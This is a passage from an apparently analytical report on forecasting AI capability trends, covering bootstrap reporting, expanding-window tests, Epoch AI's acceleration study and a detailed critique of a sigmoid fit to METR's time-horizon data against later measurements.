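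Simulated errors can also be far too small. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* reports a simulation for the complete mpox outbreak, with errors labelled 20%, where the Richards curve's interval for the final size is 28,998 to 29,002 cases. If each weekly count were off by 20%, the total would be uncertain by several per cent, or more than a thousand cases. The simulated noise may have been 0.2 cases instead of 20%. Plotting a few simulated series beside the real one would reveal such a mistake.

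### What to report

A reader needs to know the bootstrap recipe, the error model, the scale and the number of refits. The results should then include:

- The share of failed fits. A cautious analyst can count every failure against the conclusion. In the invented series, the 5% of refits with the lowest ceilings lie below about 300 minutes. If 4% of all refits had failed and might belong in that group, the limit would fall to about 245.
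- The share with no finite ceiling, counting zero and negative values of c and anything stuck at a program's upper bound for K. For the invented series this is about 12%.
- A one-sided limit for K. If more than 2.5% of refits have no ceiling, a two-sided 95% interval has no upper end, and "above 280 minutes" (with the small-sample correction) is a more accurate statement than any range.
- The same limit for other values of ν, or at least for one curve that brakes early and one that brakes late.
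- Forecasts as percentiles for specific dates, with the share of refits that have become infinite by then.

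## Testing the curves on later data

A curve can fit old measurements well and still forecast badly, as the Richards curve did for mpox. A more direct test is to compare its forecasts with measurements that were not used to fit it. An analyst can do this with existing data by leaving the later points out of the fit, or can publish a forecast and wait for measurements of new AI models.

### The expanding-window test

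The expanding-window test has four steps:

1. Fit every candidate curve to the first m points.
2. Forecast some or all of the later points and record the errors.
3. Add the next point to the training data, refit and forecast again, until no points remain.
4. Average the squared errors for each curve and compare the averages.

An expanding window keeps all earlier points when a new one is added, whereas the usual alternative, a rolling window, drops the oldest. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) recommends expanding windows for short series because every fit then uses all the data available so far. Keeping the early points also helps when looking for a ceiling, since they show how fast growth was before any slowdown.

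The minimum training size, m, must exceed the number of curve parameters, preferably by two or three. But a larger m leaves fewer forecasts. A series of n points gives n − m − h + 1 forecasts h steps ahead, so ten points with m = 6 give four forecasts one step ahead and only two three steps ahead. Inoue (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, warns that trying several window sizes can amount to data snooping, so fixing m in advance is best. Tashman complains that forecasting researchers had not formally analysed such choices, which made their studies hard to replicate and compare.

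The test should forecast as far ahead as the decision that depends on the forecast requires. Errors should be measured on the same scale as the fit, which is logarithmic for time horizons.

Here is the test on the ten invented measurements, with m = 6 and forecasts one step (four months) ahead. The last column is a simple benchmark, a straight line through the logs of the latest three points.

| Points used | Next measurement (min) | Exponential | Logistic | Three-point line |
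|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 62 | 58 | 46 | 49 |
| 7 | 100 | 94 | 88 | 85 |
| 8 | 115 | 151 | 160 | 179 |
| 9 | 200 | 210 | 166 | 166 |
| Typical error | | 16% | 28% | 32% |

The exponential forecasts more accurately than the logistic in all four rounds, although the data came from a logistic. The logistic is only slightly more accurate than the three-point line. Its third parameter, the ceiling, mostly follows the noise. The fitted ceiling is 85 minutes after six points, about 575 after seven, absent after eight, 370 after nine and 730 after ten. There are only two forecasts a year ahead, and each curve is more accurate in one of them. The logistic is far more accurate for year 5, but a four-month test cannot detect this because the curves hardly separate in that time.

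Simple forecasting methods are harder to beat than they look. MacRae (2018), in *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*, compared several methods on 25 data series for technologies going out of use. For short-range forecasts, a straight line through the last three points consistently matched or beat S-curves, averages of similar series and a panel of 250 managers. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) recommends always including the no-change forecast, which repeats the last value, as a baseline. That forecast is too easy to beat when a series doubles every six months, so a short trend line is a better baseline there.

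### Why four forecasts are fewer than they seem

The forecasts in an expanding-window test are not independent, partly because they share training data. The fit to seven points uses all six points from the previous fit. Forecasts also share targets when they reach more than one step ahead. The ninth invented measurement, 115 minutes, is 15% below the true curve. Exponentials fitted to six, seven and eight points forecast 140, 146 and 151 minutes for it, so one low measurement produces three misses in the same direction.

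Even the best possible forecasts have correlated errors when the periods they cover overlap. Suppose the level of a series changes by an independent random shock every four months, and someone forecasts a year ahead each time. Each error is then the sum of three shocks, and consecutive errors share two of them, so their correlation is two thirds.

*Statistically significant forecasting improvements* (Ashley, 2003) simulated pairs of error series to find how large the ratio of two mean squared errors must be to be significant at the 5% level. The first row below assumes that all errors are independent. The other rows assume that the two models tend to miss in the same direction, which makes the models easier to compare.

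| Correlation between the two models' errors | Correlation between successive errors | Ratio needed with 10 forecasts | Ratio needed with 40 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.18 | 1.70 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.69 | 1.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.31 | 1.81 |

Ashley concludes that a 20% reduction in mean squared error typically needs more than 100 forecasts to be significant. In the invented series, the logistic's mean squared error is 2.9 times the exponential's. With four forecasts and independent errors, the ratio would have to exceed about 9 to be significant, so the exponential's smaller error in all four rounds is weak evidence that it forecasts better.

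### Epoch AI's study of acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI used expanding windows to ask whether AI progress had sped up. It studied four metrics:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5;
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon;
- a mathematics index, built from question-level results on several benchmarks by much the same method as the ECI;
- a similar index built from results on WeirdML V2.

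Epoch AI prepared each series in the four ways described earlier, from records only to daily interpolation, and fitted eight curves to each version by unweighted least squares. The first was a straight line, and the second was two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The third was either a straight line or a line with one bend, chosen by BIC. The other five were smooth curves that could only accelerate or stay straight: a line with an added t·ln t term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola.

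The first training window contained at least four or five points for each curve. It ended in January 2024 for time horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. After each fit, Epoch AI calculated the root mean square error for the next point and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had decided beforehand to use the six-month error as the primary measure. That error covers all points within six months, so many of the forecasts it averages reach only a few weeks or months ahead.

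To check how stable the rankings were, Epoch AI dropped each observation in turn (or blocks of 10% for daily data) and ranked the curves again. A curve joined the best-performing set if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials, so one such trial was enough in a series of 20 points or fewer. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test. It shows how much the ranking depends on individual models, but not whether data from a different two years would have produced the same ranking.

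Across the three metrics that showed acceleration (the ECI, log time horizons and the mathematics index), the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also did well on individual metrics, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

A single straight line did best on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained models for the benchmark's unusual conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test had little power to find a break. The three accelerating metrics concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, and Epoch AI cautions that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

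These results rest on little independent evidence. The period from June 2024 to April 2026 contains only three non-overlapping six-month periods, and for WeirdML there are only two. The separate lines also benefit from hindsight. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, so a forecaster in June would have had no reason to divide the models that way. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* describes a subtler problem, data leakage, in which later data influence the training set, for example when a whole series is normalised before it is split. The ECI is vulnerable to this because Epoch AI estimates all models' scores together. A model released in 2026 affects the estimated difficulty of benchmarks, which in turn affects the scores of models from 2024. The effect may be small, but the only way to remove it is to recalculate the index at each cutoff.

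The study cannot rule out a ceiling, because none of its eight curves had one. The separate lines and the line with a bend could have shown a slowdown, so the results are evidence that growth on those three metrics had not slowed by early 2026. But on the ECI scale, an S-curve still far below its ceiling would have forecast the next six months about as well as Epoch AI's exponential did.

### When AIC and forecasts disagree

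Rovai (2026), in *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery*, gives an example in which a saturating curve fitted best but forecast worst. The subject is a toy system, a program that proposes equations, checks them on random examples and adds the valid ones to a growing set of rules. In five long runs the program searched for rules about lists of numbers for 500 rounds. Rovai compared a power law for the number of rules, N = a·t^b, with a version that levels off:

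N = a·t^k / (1 + μ·t^k).

When μ is positive, this curve has a ceiling of a/μ. When μ is zero, it is a power law.

Rovai fitted a saturating curve and a power law to the first 200, 300 and 500 rounds of five runs, and the saturating curve had the lower AIC in every case. When Rovai fitted both curves to only the first 100 rounds and forecast the other 400, the power law forecast better in all five runs.

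| Run | Power law, forecast error (rules) | Saturating curve, forecast error (rules) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 484 |
| 1 | 80 | 148 |
| 2 | 85 | 153 |
| 3 | 11 | 78 |
| 4 | 23 | 504 |

Rovai's explanation is that the runs had probably not saturated. They ended with 912 to 1,210 rules, about where the fitted curves implied saturation would begin. When fitted to only the first 100 rounds, the curves with the extra parameter placed the slowdown too early, so their forecasts were too low.

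The two results conflict less than they appear to, because they use different numbers of rounds. The saturating curve had the better AIC in all five runs only when fitted to at least 200 rounds. The forecasts used the first 100, where it had the better AIC in just three runs. The saturating curve could therefore describe all 500 rounds better and still forecast badly from the first 100. Successive counts in a run are also strongly correlated, which exaggerates differences in AIC, and Rovai acknowledges that such comparisons can be fragile.

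Rovai also tried two real libraries of computer-checked mathematics, and a different curve forecast better on each. For mathlib4, curves fitted to the first 30 months of new files forecast the next 30 months with an error of 3,279 files for the saturating curve and 23,896 for the power law. Even the saturating curve's error was about a third of the library's final size. For mathcomp, measured by the number of changes to its code, the power law's error was 471 and the saturating curve's was 31,704. The library had only 3,083 changes in total, so a forecast that was too low could not have missed by that much. The saturating curve must have risen steeply instead of levelling off, as this formula does when μ is negative.

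Neither library measures AI ability, and a program that collects rules about lists has no obvious connection with frontier models. But fitted curves are also known to level off too early in other fields. *Classical Mathematical Models for Description and Prediction of Experimental Tumor Growth* (2014) fitted curves to the first five measurements of tumours in mice. The generalised logistic was flexible enough to follow those five points closely, but it often levelled off too soon and predicted later growth poorly.

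### Can fit identify the true curve?

With real data, nobody knows which formula is right, so Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, simulated data from known curves. They collected 29 models from the forecasting literature and sorted them into three classes by when the inflection point comes. They then tried to select models by fit and stability. They found it easier to identify a class of plausible models than the single best one.

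For a capability series, the equivalent would be to conclude that growth slows early or late, without choosing between, say, a logistic and a Richards curve. Even that is difficult before the series reaches its inflection point, because early-slowing and late-slowing curves are distinguished by when the inflection occurs.

The stability of parameter estimates is also an imperfect guide to whether a formula is right. *The impact of heterogeneity and ill-conditioning on diffusion model parameter estimates* simulated sales of new products with a flexible adoption model, then fitted the same model to the simulated data. The estimates still drifted systematically as points were added, in some cases much more than those of a simpler model, yet the flexible model gave better forecasts. Drifting estimates therefore do not prove that the formula is wrong, and they should be expected with short series.

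In a later review, *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations* (2001), Meade and Islam drew four principles from research on how new products spread. No single curve is best for every process. Forecasts that use a fixed ceiling estimated from the data are hard to beat. Simpler curves tend to forecast better than complex ones. The accuracy of a curve's short-term forecasts is a good indication of whether the curve is suitable. This last principle should be applied with care before the inflection point, where the wrong curve can forecast better in every short-term test, as it did in the invented series.

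### Combining forecasts

In 1998, Meade and Islam responded to the selection problem by combining the forecasts of several models, and the combinations tended to outperform the individual models. *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models*, which pooled 49 methods for forecasting economic series, gives the usual reasoning that averaging can improve the forecast when every model is only an approximation. It tried equal weights, weights inversely proportional to each method's mean squared error so far, medians, and putting all the weight on the method that had performed best so far.

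For year 5 of the invented series, the exponential forecasts 2,700 minutes and the logistic 620, so an equal-weight average gives 1,660. Inverse-error weights from the expanding-window test give about 2,200, because the exponential did better over four months. The true value is 670. Both averages are closer to it than the exponential alone, but the inverse-error average is worse than the equal-weight one because it uses short-range accuracy to weight a long-range forecast.

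*Sliding simulation* avoids that mismatch by choosing a method separately for each forecast distance, according to its accuracy on held-out data at that distance. On 111 series from a well-known forecasting competition, this beat the competition's best method by a large margin. This is difficult to do with capability series because they lack held-out data. A three-year series provides almost no past two-year forecasts to judge.

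Christodoulos, Michalakelis and Varoutas (2011), in *On the combination of exponential smoothing and diffusion forecasts*, combined methods differently. They took a ceiling K from a fitted S-curve and made a forecast of the recent trend approach it. If the current level is S and the latest gain per period is T, each later gain is φ times the one before, with

φ = (K − S) / (K − S + T).

With a level of 60, a latest gain of 5 and a ceiling of 80, φ is 0.8 and the next gains are 4, 3.2 and 2.6. The gains add up to 20, so the forecast levels off at the ceiling.

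For broadband subscriptions in OECD countries, this cut the logistic's average error over 30 months from 10.9% to 2.0%. The Gompertz's error barely fell, from 5.2% to 5.1%. Half of the half-yearly data points were interpolated from annual figures, so the five test points contain less information than five measurements would. More importantly, the method applies only after the inflection point, once the estimate of the ceiling, K, is realistic. Christodoulos and colleagues note that S-curve models tend to be unstable before then. For an AI series with no visible bend, the error in K would carry over into the method's forecasts.

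### Registering a forecast in advance

All these tests reuse data that the analyst has already seen. Forecasting competitions avoid this by withholding the test data. Forecasting the results of unreleased AI models also avoids it, because nobody can fit a curve to measurements that do not exist yet. Such a forecast is worth registering only if it is for a date when the rival curves differ by more than the measurement error.

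Suppose the two curves predict log values a and b, and the future measurement has a standard deviation of σ on the log scale. Deciding for whichever curve is closer gives the wrong answer with probability

Φ(−|a − b| / 2σ).

To keep this at 5%, the curves must be 3.3σ apart. With METR's usual σ of about 0.35, one curve must be 3.2 times as high as the other. With σ = 0.2, 1.9 times as high is enough.

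In the invented series, the exponential and the logistic with a ceiling of 730 minutes first differ by a factor of 3.2 about 1.7 years after the last measurement. The exponential then stands at about 1,850 minutes and the logistic at 570. The full procedure is as follows:

1. Name the test and its version, the scale, and the rule for choosing the model. "The highest 50% time horizon among models released by that date" is clear, but "the frontier" is not.
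2. Publish the data, the code and both curves with all their parameters. Whoever predicts saturation has to commit to a ceiling.
3. Estimate σ for a future measurement, including the scatter between releases as well as the test's own error.
4. Find the first date when the curves are at least 3.3σ apart, and check that the test can measure both values. The midpoint here is about 1,030 minutes, or 17 hours. METR's suite, as it stood in May 2026, could not have settled this forecast.
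5. State which results count for each side, and leave a band in the middle for no verdict. Here, a result above 1,300 minutes favours the exponential by at least ten to one, and a result below 800 favours the logistic by as much. If either curve is right, the result has about an 83% chance of landing on its side and a 1% chance of landing on the other.
6. Say what happens if the test changes, if nobody measures the leading model, or if a result has no upper limit.
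7. Publish everything with a date, and report the outcome whichever way it goes.

Committing to a ceiling in step 2 matters because no result can rule out a vague prediction of saturation. A logistic with a ceiling of 2,000 minutes also fits the ten invented points, and it predicts about 1,000 minutes on the test date, in the middle of the undecided band. A measurement of 1,850 minutes would be strong evidence against a ceiling of 730 minutes, much weaker evidence against 2,000, and almost none against 20,000.

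Later data can settle claims about the pace of progress sooner than claims about a ceiling. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 an ECI of 152, with an interval from 149 to 157, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. Two forecasts must therefore differ by 6.6 points before the data can distinguish them. If one forecast has the frontier continuing to gain 14 points a year and the other has it gaining 7, they will differ by that much after about eleven months. If the second forecast is for no further progress, it takes less than six months. Scatter between releases would lengthen both waits somewhat.

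## A worked dispute: sigmoid or exponential in METR's time horizons

Two curves fitted to the same METR time horizons gave opposite forecasts. METR's exponential kept doubling, while the sigmoid that Ge, Bastani and Bastani published in February 2026 was already past its fastest growth. METR has since measured several stronger models, so both forecasts can be checked.

### METR's exponential and the alternatives it considered

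METR's trend is a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons,

log h = β₀ + β₁·d,

where h is a model's 50% time horizon and d its release date. METR reported an R² of 0.98 for this line, which is less impressive than it sounds. The 15 frontier models that Ge and colleagues used run from about 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, or some 12 doublings. Over such a range R² can be 0.98 even though a typical model misses the line by a factor of 1.45.

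In its 2025 paper, METR fitted an exponential, a straight line and a hyperbola to the time horizons of models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. METR rejects the logistic partly because of the unstable ceilings described earlier, and partly because nothing in the series shows growth slowing. METR is right about the ceilings, but it also calls the logistic a "poor fit", which can't be strictly true, because a logistic with a high enough ceiling is practically an exponential.

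Ge and colleagues describe METR's position differently. In their introduction, they cite appendix D.1 of METR's paper and write that METR estimated a sigmoid, found an inflection point far in the future, and therefore ruled out a near-term plateau. They later describe the comparisons in that appendix as informal and lacking quantitative evidence, which is hard to square with an estimated inflection date. METR mentions no such date in its own summary of its reasons. The disagreement matters because an unstable estimate of the ceiling is a reason to make no claim about saturation, whereas a distant inflection point would be a forecast.

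### The sigmoid and its mean squared error

Ge and colleagues fitted

h = γ·σ(δ₁·d + δ₂), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)),

to the 15 horizons in minutes. This is the ordinary three-parameter logistic, with γ as the ceiling. The inflection point came out at 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint. They compared the fit with METR's exponential by mean squared error, the average squared gap in minutes between curve and measurement. The sigmoid scored 27.37 and the exponential 339.93.

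Those two numbers are not comparable, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. The sigmoid has three parameters and the exponential two. More importantly, the sigmoid was chosen to minimise this error, while METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm.

METR's original estimates for the 15 models are public, so anyone can check how much the mismatch matters. Refitting the curves to rounded versions of these estimates gives mean squared errors of about 27 for the sigmoid and 320 for an exponential fitted METR's way, close to the published figures. An exponential fitted to minutes, as the sigmoid was, has an error of about 88. So around four fifths of the reported gap comes from fitting the two curves differently.

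| Model | METR's estimate | Sigmoid | Exponential fitted to logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 2 s | 0.0002 s | 1.4 s |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5 min | 22 s | 4 min |
| o3 (April 2025) | 92 min | 84 min | 62 min |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 110 min | 117 min | 83 min |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 min | 129 min | 92 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 162 min | 163 min | 132 min |

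The last four models account for 96% of the exponential's squared error, and the exponential is too low for all four. It lost the comparison because recent models had done better than the long-run trend, which is an odd basis for arguing that growth is levelling off.

### Auditing the fit

Ge and colleagues do not give a value for the ceiling, γ, but a logistic is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, here 6 June 2025. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's time horizons for the two models released on either side of that date as 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 50 minutes for Grok 4. Interpolating between them gives 103 minutes at the inflection point and therefore a ceiling of about 206 minutes. The refit gives roughly 205 minutes, or 3.4 hours. The best model in the data had already reached 79% of the refitted ceiling.

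Fitting the sigmoid in minutes gives the early models almost no influence. Its early doubling time is just under 90 days, less than half of METR's estimate for the period since 2019, so it puts GPT-4's horizon at 22 seconds and GPT-2's at a tiny fraction of a second. These errors are enormous when measured in doublings, but they barely affect the fit because they are at most about five minutes. A logistic fitted to the logs of the same 15 horizons does best with a negative c (the inverse of the ceiling), which means that growth was faster than exponential. The residuals from METR's straight line are mostly negative in the middle of the series and positive at both ends, the opposite of the pattern that saturation would produce.

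If errors had the same size in minutes for every model, the logistic's AICc would be about 14 points lower than the exponential's, a large margin in the logistic's favor. However, once the scores are corrected for the difference in scale, the exponential with multiplicative errors beats the sigmoid with additive errors by about 12 points. Much of this margin comes from the oldest models, since a typical error of five minutes makes no sense for a horizon of two seconds. The result supports multiplicative errors, and therefore the log scale, but it does not rule out a ceiling.

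Nearly all the evidence for saturation in this series depends on the last point, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Without it, the best ceiling for a logistic fitted in minutes rises from about 205 minutes to around 300, and an exponential's sum of squares is only about a tenth larger than the logistic's. The exponential then has the better AICc.

The sigmoid could already have been tested on Claude Opus 4.5, which is not among the 15 models. Anthropic released it five days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR added it to its chart on 19 December 2025, more than seven weeks before the date on the preprint. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its 50% horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes, the highest then recorded. The sigmoid gives 2.7 hours for that release date and has a ceiling of 3.4 hours. An exponential fitted to the horizons in minutes, leaving out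 GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, passes through about 225 minutes in late November. That is almost exactly midway between the 162 minutes measured for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the 289 for Opus 4.5. With both models included, even a fit in minutes shows practically no sign of a ceiling.

The omission may have an innocent explanation, such as a dataset downloaded in early December. METR also added GPT-5.2 only five days before the preprint's date, too late for most authors to redo their analysis. Still, a reader of the preprint could not have known that the curve had already failed its first test.

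The fitted sigmoid's inflection point falls five and a half months before the last measurement. Early sigmoid fits tend to place the inflection point just before the end of the data, whether or not growth is slowing.

Ge and colleagues give no interval for the ceiling or the inflection date. The usual interval would have made the result look more certain than it was. On the raw scale, a profile likelihood gives a 95% interval of roughly 185 to 250 minutes for the ceiling, and Opus 4.5's horizon is well above that range. The interval is narrow because the calculation assumes that growth is logistic and that every horizon has the same small error. The fitted sigmoid typically misses the measured horizons by about five minutes, but METR's January 2026 interval for GPT-5 alone runs from 117 to 480 minutes.

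As Ge and colleagues point out in support of the sigmoid, horizons did rise almost in a straight line when measured in minutes, from 22 for o1-preview in September 2024 to 162 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That increase is also 2.9 doublings, or one every 150 days. Linear and exponential growth were both reasonable descriptions of those fourteen months.

### A product of base ability and reasoning

Ge and colleagues did not rest their case on the single sigmoid. They proposed a mechanism in which the time horizon is a product of two abilities,

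h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d)),

where b is the ability of the base model and r the contribution of training to reason at length. The second term applies only to models with reasoning switched on. Their story is that base models improved exponentially through more data and larger size, then levelled off because further scaling was too expensive. Reasoning arrived in late 2024 and kept the total growing. If b and r are both sigmoids, the total must eventually level off too, unless something new comes along.

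They fitted this model to METR's individual task results instead of the finished horizons, and tried three shapes for b and r.

| Shape of b and r | Mean squared error in minutes |
|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 203.69 |
| Spline (a flexible piecewise polynomial) | 511.80 |
| Exponential | 2,874.67 |

They take the sigmoid's low mean squared error as a sign that, within this model, sigmoid growth is more plausible than exponential growth. But these fits don't minimise mean squared error either. When γ₂ is zero, the exponential version reduces to a plain exponential, which can score 88 on the same horizons, so its score of 2,875 can't be the best that exponential growth could do. An error of about 208 minutes on one recent model would be enough to produce that score. All three versions also score far worse than the simple sigmoid, which scores 27.

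The fitted inflection dates, given without uncertainty intervals, are 21 November 2024 for base ability (b) and 6 June 2026 for reasoning (r). The last listed model that is clearly not a reasoning model is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month before the estimated inflection in b. After that, b appears only in the product of b and r, where faster growth in b can offset slower growth in r. The data therefore probably cannot date the inflection in b to within months. The estimated inflection in r is more than half a year after the last measurement, so it depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

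#### What the theorem establishes

The paper also proves a theorem about a simplified version of the model, with k sigmoids whose inflection points are spaced α apart (α at least 2):

f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)·…·σ(x − kα).

It has three parts:

- Before time 0, f grows like exp(kx), to within a factor of five.
- Between the inflection points, f behaves roughly like exp(−(α/2)·(k − x/α)²), so it still grows, but by a shrinking factor.
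- After the last inflection point, f lies between 1/4 and 1, which means that growth is over.

The relative growth rate shows why. It is the sum of 1 − σ(x − iα) over all the components. A component far below its inflection point adds 1 to the rate, and one far above it adds nothing. With three components, the rate is about 3 at first, then 2, then 1, then 0.

The theorem is correct, but it can't show that a plateau is near, because it contains no dates and takes the number of components as given. A product of bounded factors is bounded whatever AI systems do. In the simplified model, every term in the growth rate can only fall, so doubling times can only lengthen, whereas METR's estimated doubling time is shorter for models since 2023 than for models since 2019. The model that Ge and colleagues fitted, which the theorem does not cover, can accelerate for a while because a factor of 1 + γ₂·r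 starts out flat and then rises quickly.

#### Two forecasts in one paper

The product model and the single sigmoid also disagree with each other. Ge and colleagues report that the product model stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. The exponential refitted to the 15 horizons reaches about 4.8 hours on that date, well above the single sigmoid's ceiling of 3.4 hours. The product model's own ceiling can be estimated roughly from its second inflection date, in June 2026, when r is at half its maximum. The horizon is then about 4.4 hours, and further progress in reasoning could at most double it, to roughly nine hours, plus any growth left in base ability.

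How much this matters depends on the paper's stated aim, which is to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to establish a rigorous forecast of its own. For that purpose, the sigmoid only has to be a reasonable alternative. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible, list in-sample evaluation and the untested multiplication of abilities among their limitations, and ask for later data to decide which models forecast better. The title has since become bolder, changing from a question about whether AI capabilities are increasing exponentially in the preprint to *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* in the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference. The ICML abstract still gives the modest aim, along with the claim that the data do not support exponential growth even in the shorter term.

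### The same data with four trends

A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's task results, mentioned earlier in connection with information criteria, gives a better idea of how much the data could say at that point. It ends with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and replaces METR's two-stage procedure with one joint model of the same kind as the ECI's, known as item response theory. In simplified notation,

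log-odds of success = aᵢ·(θₘ − bᵢ),

where θₘ is the ability of model m, bᵢ the difficulty of task i, and aᵢ how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of human working time, plus a random term, because two tasks of the same length can be very unequal. The estimated spread is large. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI models as an average task 4.7 times as long.

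Ability follows a trend over release dates, again with a random term for each model. The analyst tried four trends: linear (exponential growth in the horizon), quadratic, a power law and a saturating curve. Their scores were close, as already described, and their predicted probabilities were equally accurate, with a Brier score (the mean squared error of a probability) of 0.067 for all four. Yet their forecasts of when the 50% horizon would reach one month ranged from November 2027 to almost never.

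The near-tie is partly a result of the scoring method. The scores measure how well each statistical model predicts results left out of the fit. If each omitted item is one task result, the AI model's other results still give a good estimate of its ability, and the random term accounts for any distance from the trend, so the trend's shape hardly affects the score. Leaving out the newest AI models entirely would be a harder test, and closer to what a forecaster needs.

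The definition of success affected the forecast much less than the choice of trend did. An 80% horizon can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a randomly chosen task of that length, and the two differ by about a factor of ten because hard tasks lower the average success rate. With equal weight on the quadratic and power-law trends, which both accelerate, changing the definition moved the forecast date for an 80% horizon of 125 years by less than a year, from June 2030 to April 2031. A METR statistician who had built a similar model commented that his 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's, so it is uncertain even whether the correction should lengthen or shorten METR's horizons.

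The most useful result for the dispute is that METR's data did not rule out a saturating trend, even though by then they included Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both above the ceiling implied by Ge and colleagues' sigmoid. A saturating curve could still fit by levelling off later.

### Measurements since February 2026

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint. The next table compares the two curves, each fitted to the original 15 horizons, with the later record-setting models.

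| Model | Sigmoid | Exponential since 2019 | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.7 h | 2.2 h | 4.8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.0 h | 2.9 h | about 12 h (5.3–66 h) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3.2 h | 3.6 h | about 16 h, at the limit of the suite |

Both curves' predictions for Opus 4.6 were far too low, and by similar amounts, because the curves had barely separated by early 2026. The result is therefore strong evidence against the sigmoid's ceiling but no evidence for METR's long-run exponential. The faster trend since 2023 was more accurate: starting from METR's revised estimate of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 and doubling every 131 days, it gives nearly 8 hours for Opus 4.6, well inside the interval.

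Forecasts that allowed for some acceleration were also too low. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. The long-run trend alone implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours. Cotra does not take that number literally, and Lee reports that METR's David Rein called the measurement extremely noisy. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

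Noise of that kind weakens claims of acceleration more than it weakens the rejection of a 3.4-hour ceiling. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 hours. METR could not rule out that errors in task lengths had inflated frontier horizons enough to require a 60% reduction, but that would still leave 4.8 hours. The change of task suite is a stronger objection, because the sigmoid was fitted to estimates from the old suite and the new one raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same proportion puts it at 5.3 hours, the bottom of the interval, so the sigmoid is still barely defensible on the Opus 4.6 result alone.

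Claude Mythos Preview makes that much harder. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes it as completing some tasks that take skilled people roughly 16 hours, and notes METR's warning that measurements at that level are noisy. The model's 80% horizon, which *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts at four hours, is more informative because it lies well within the suite's range. Its 50% horizon must be longer than four hours, and is therefore above the original ceiling.

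The product model's ceiling of roughly nine hours is less clearly ruled out. Opus 4.6's estimate is above that ceiling, but its interval extends below it, and the ceiling would also be higher on the new suite. Mythos Preview is evidence against the ceiling only as far as measurements near 16 hours can be trusted.

#### A plateau that came and went

The 80% horizons also show how easy it is to read a bend into recent points. They were 20 minutes for o3 and 25 for GPT-5, according to tdo, and 27 for Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder. That is less than half a doubling in seven months. An analyst fitting curves to this series at the end of 2025 would have had better grounds for announcing a plateau than Ge and colleagues had with the 50% series.

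A commenter on tdo's post called GPT-5's result strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress whose accelerating curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. The commenter could not see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's level that year, and none did. Opus 4.6 then reached just over an hour, and Mythos Preview reached four hours only a few months after the scenario's date. Some of the jump comes from the new task suite, but the rest shows that three or four consecutive releases are weak evidence about the trend.

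#### The November update

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons had taken people eight hours or less. Those tasks were long enough to register a horizon above 3.4 hours, so the apparent plateau in the 15 models was not caused by a ceiling in the task suite. By spring, however, most of the tasks were too short to measure newer models well.

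METR published results from a harder suite on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with 4.3 months in METR's January estimate for models since 2023. The rest of the title is a warning that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The product model had placed the inflection point for reasoning more than five months earlier, yet the horizon was still growing and its doubling time had shortened, which is the opposite of what that model led one to expect.

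The exponential applies to tasks whose results a computer can check. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much weaker performance on tasks that depend on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning (training on rewarded attempts) works best on checkable tasks, so the time-horizon series may be tracking the abilities that improve fastest.

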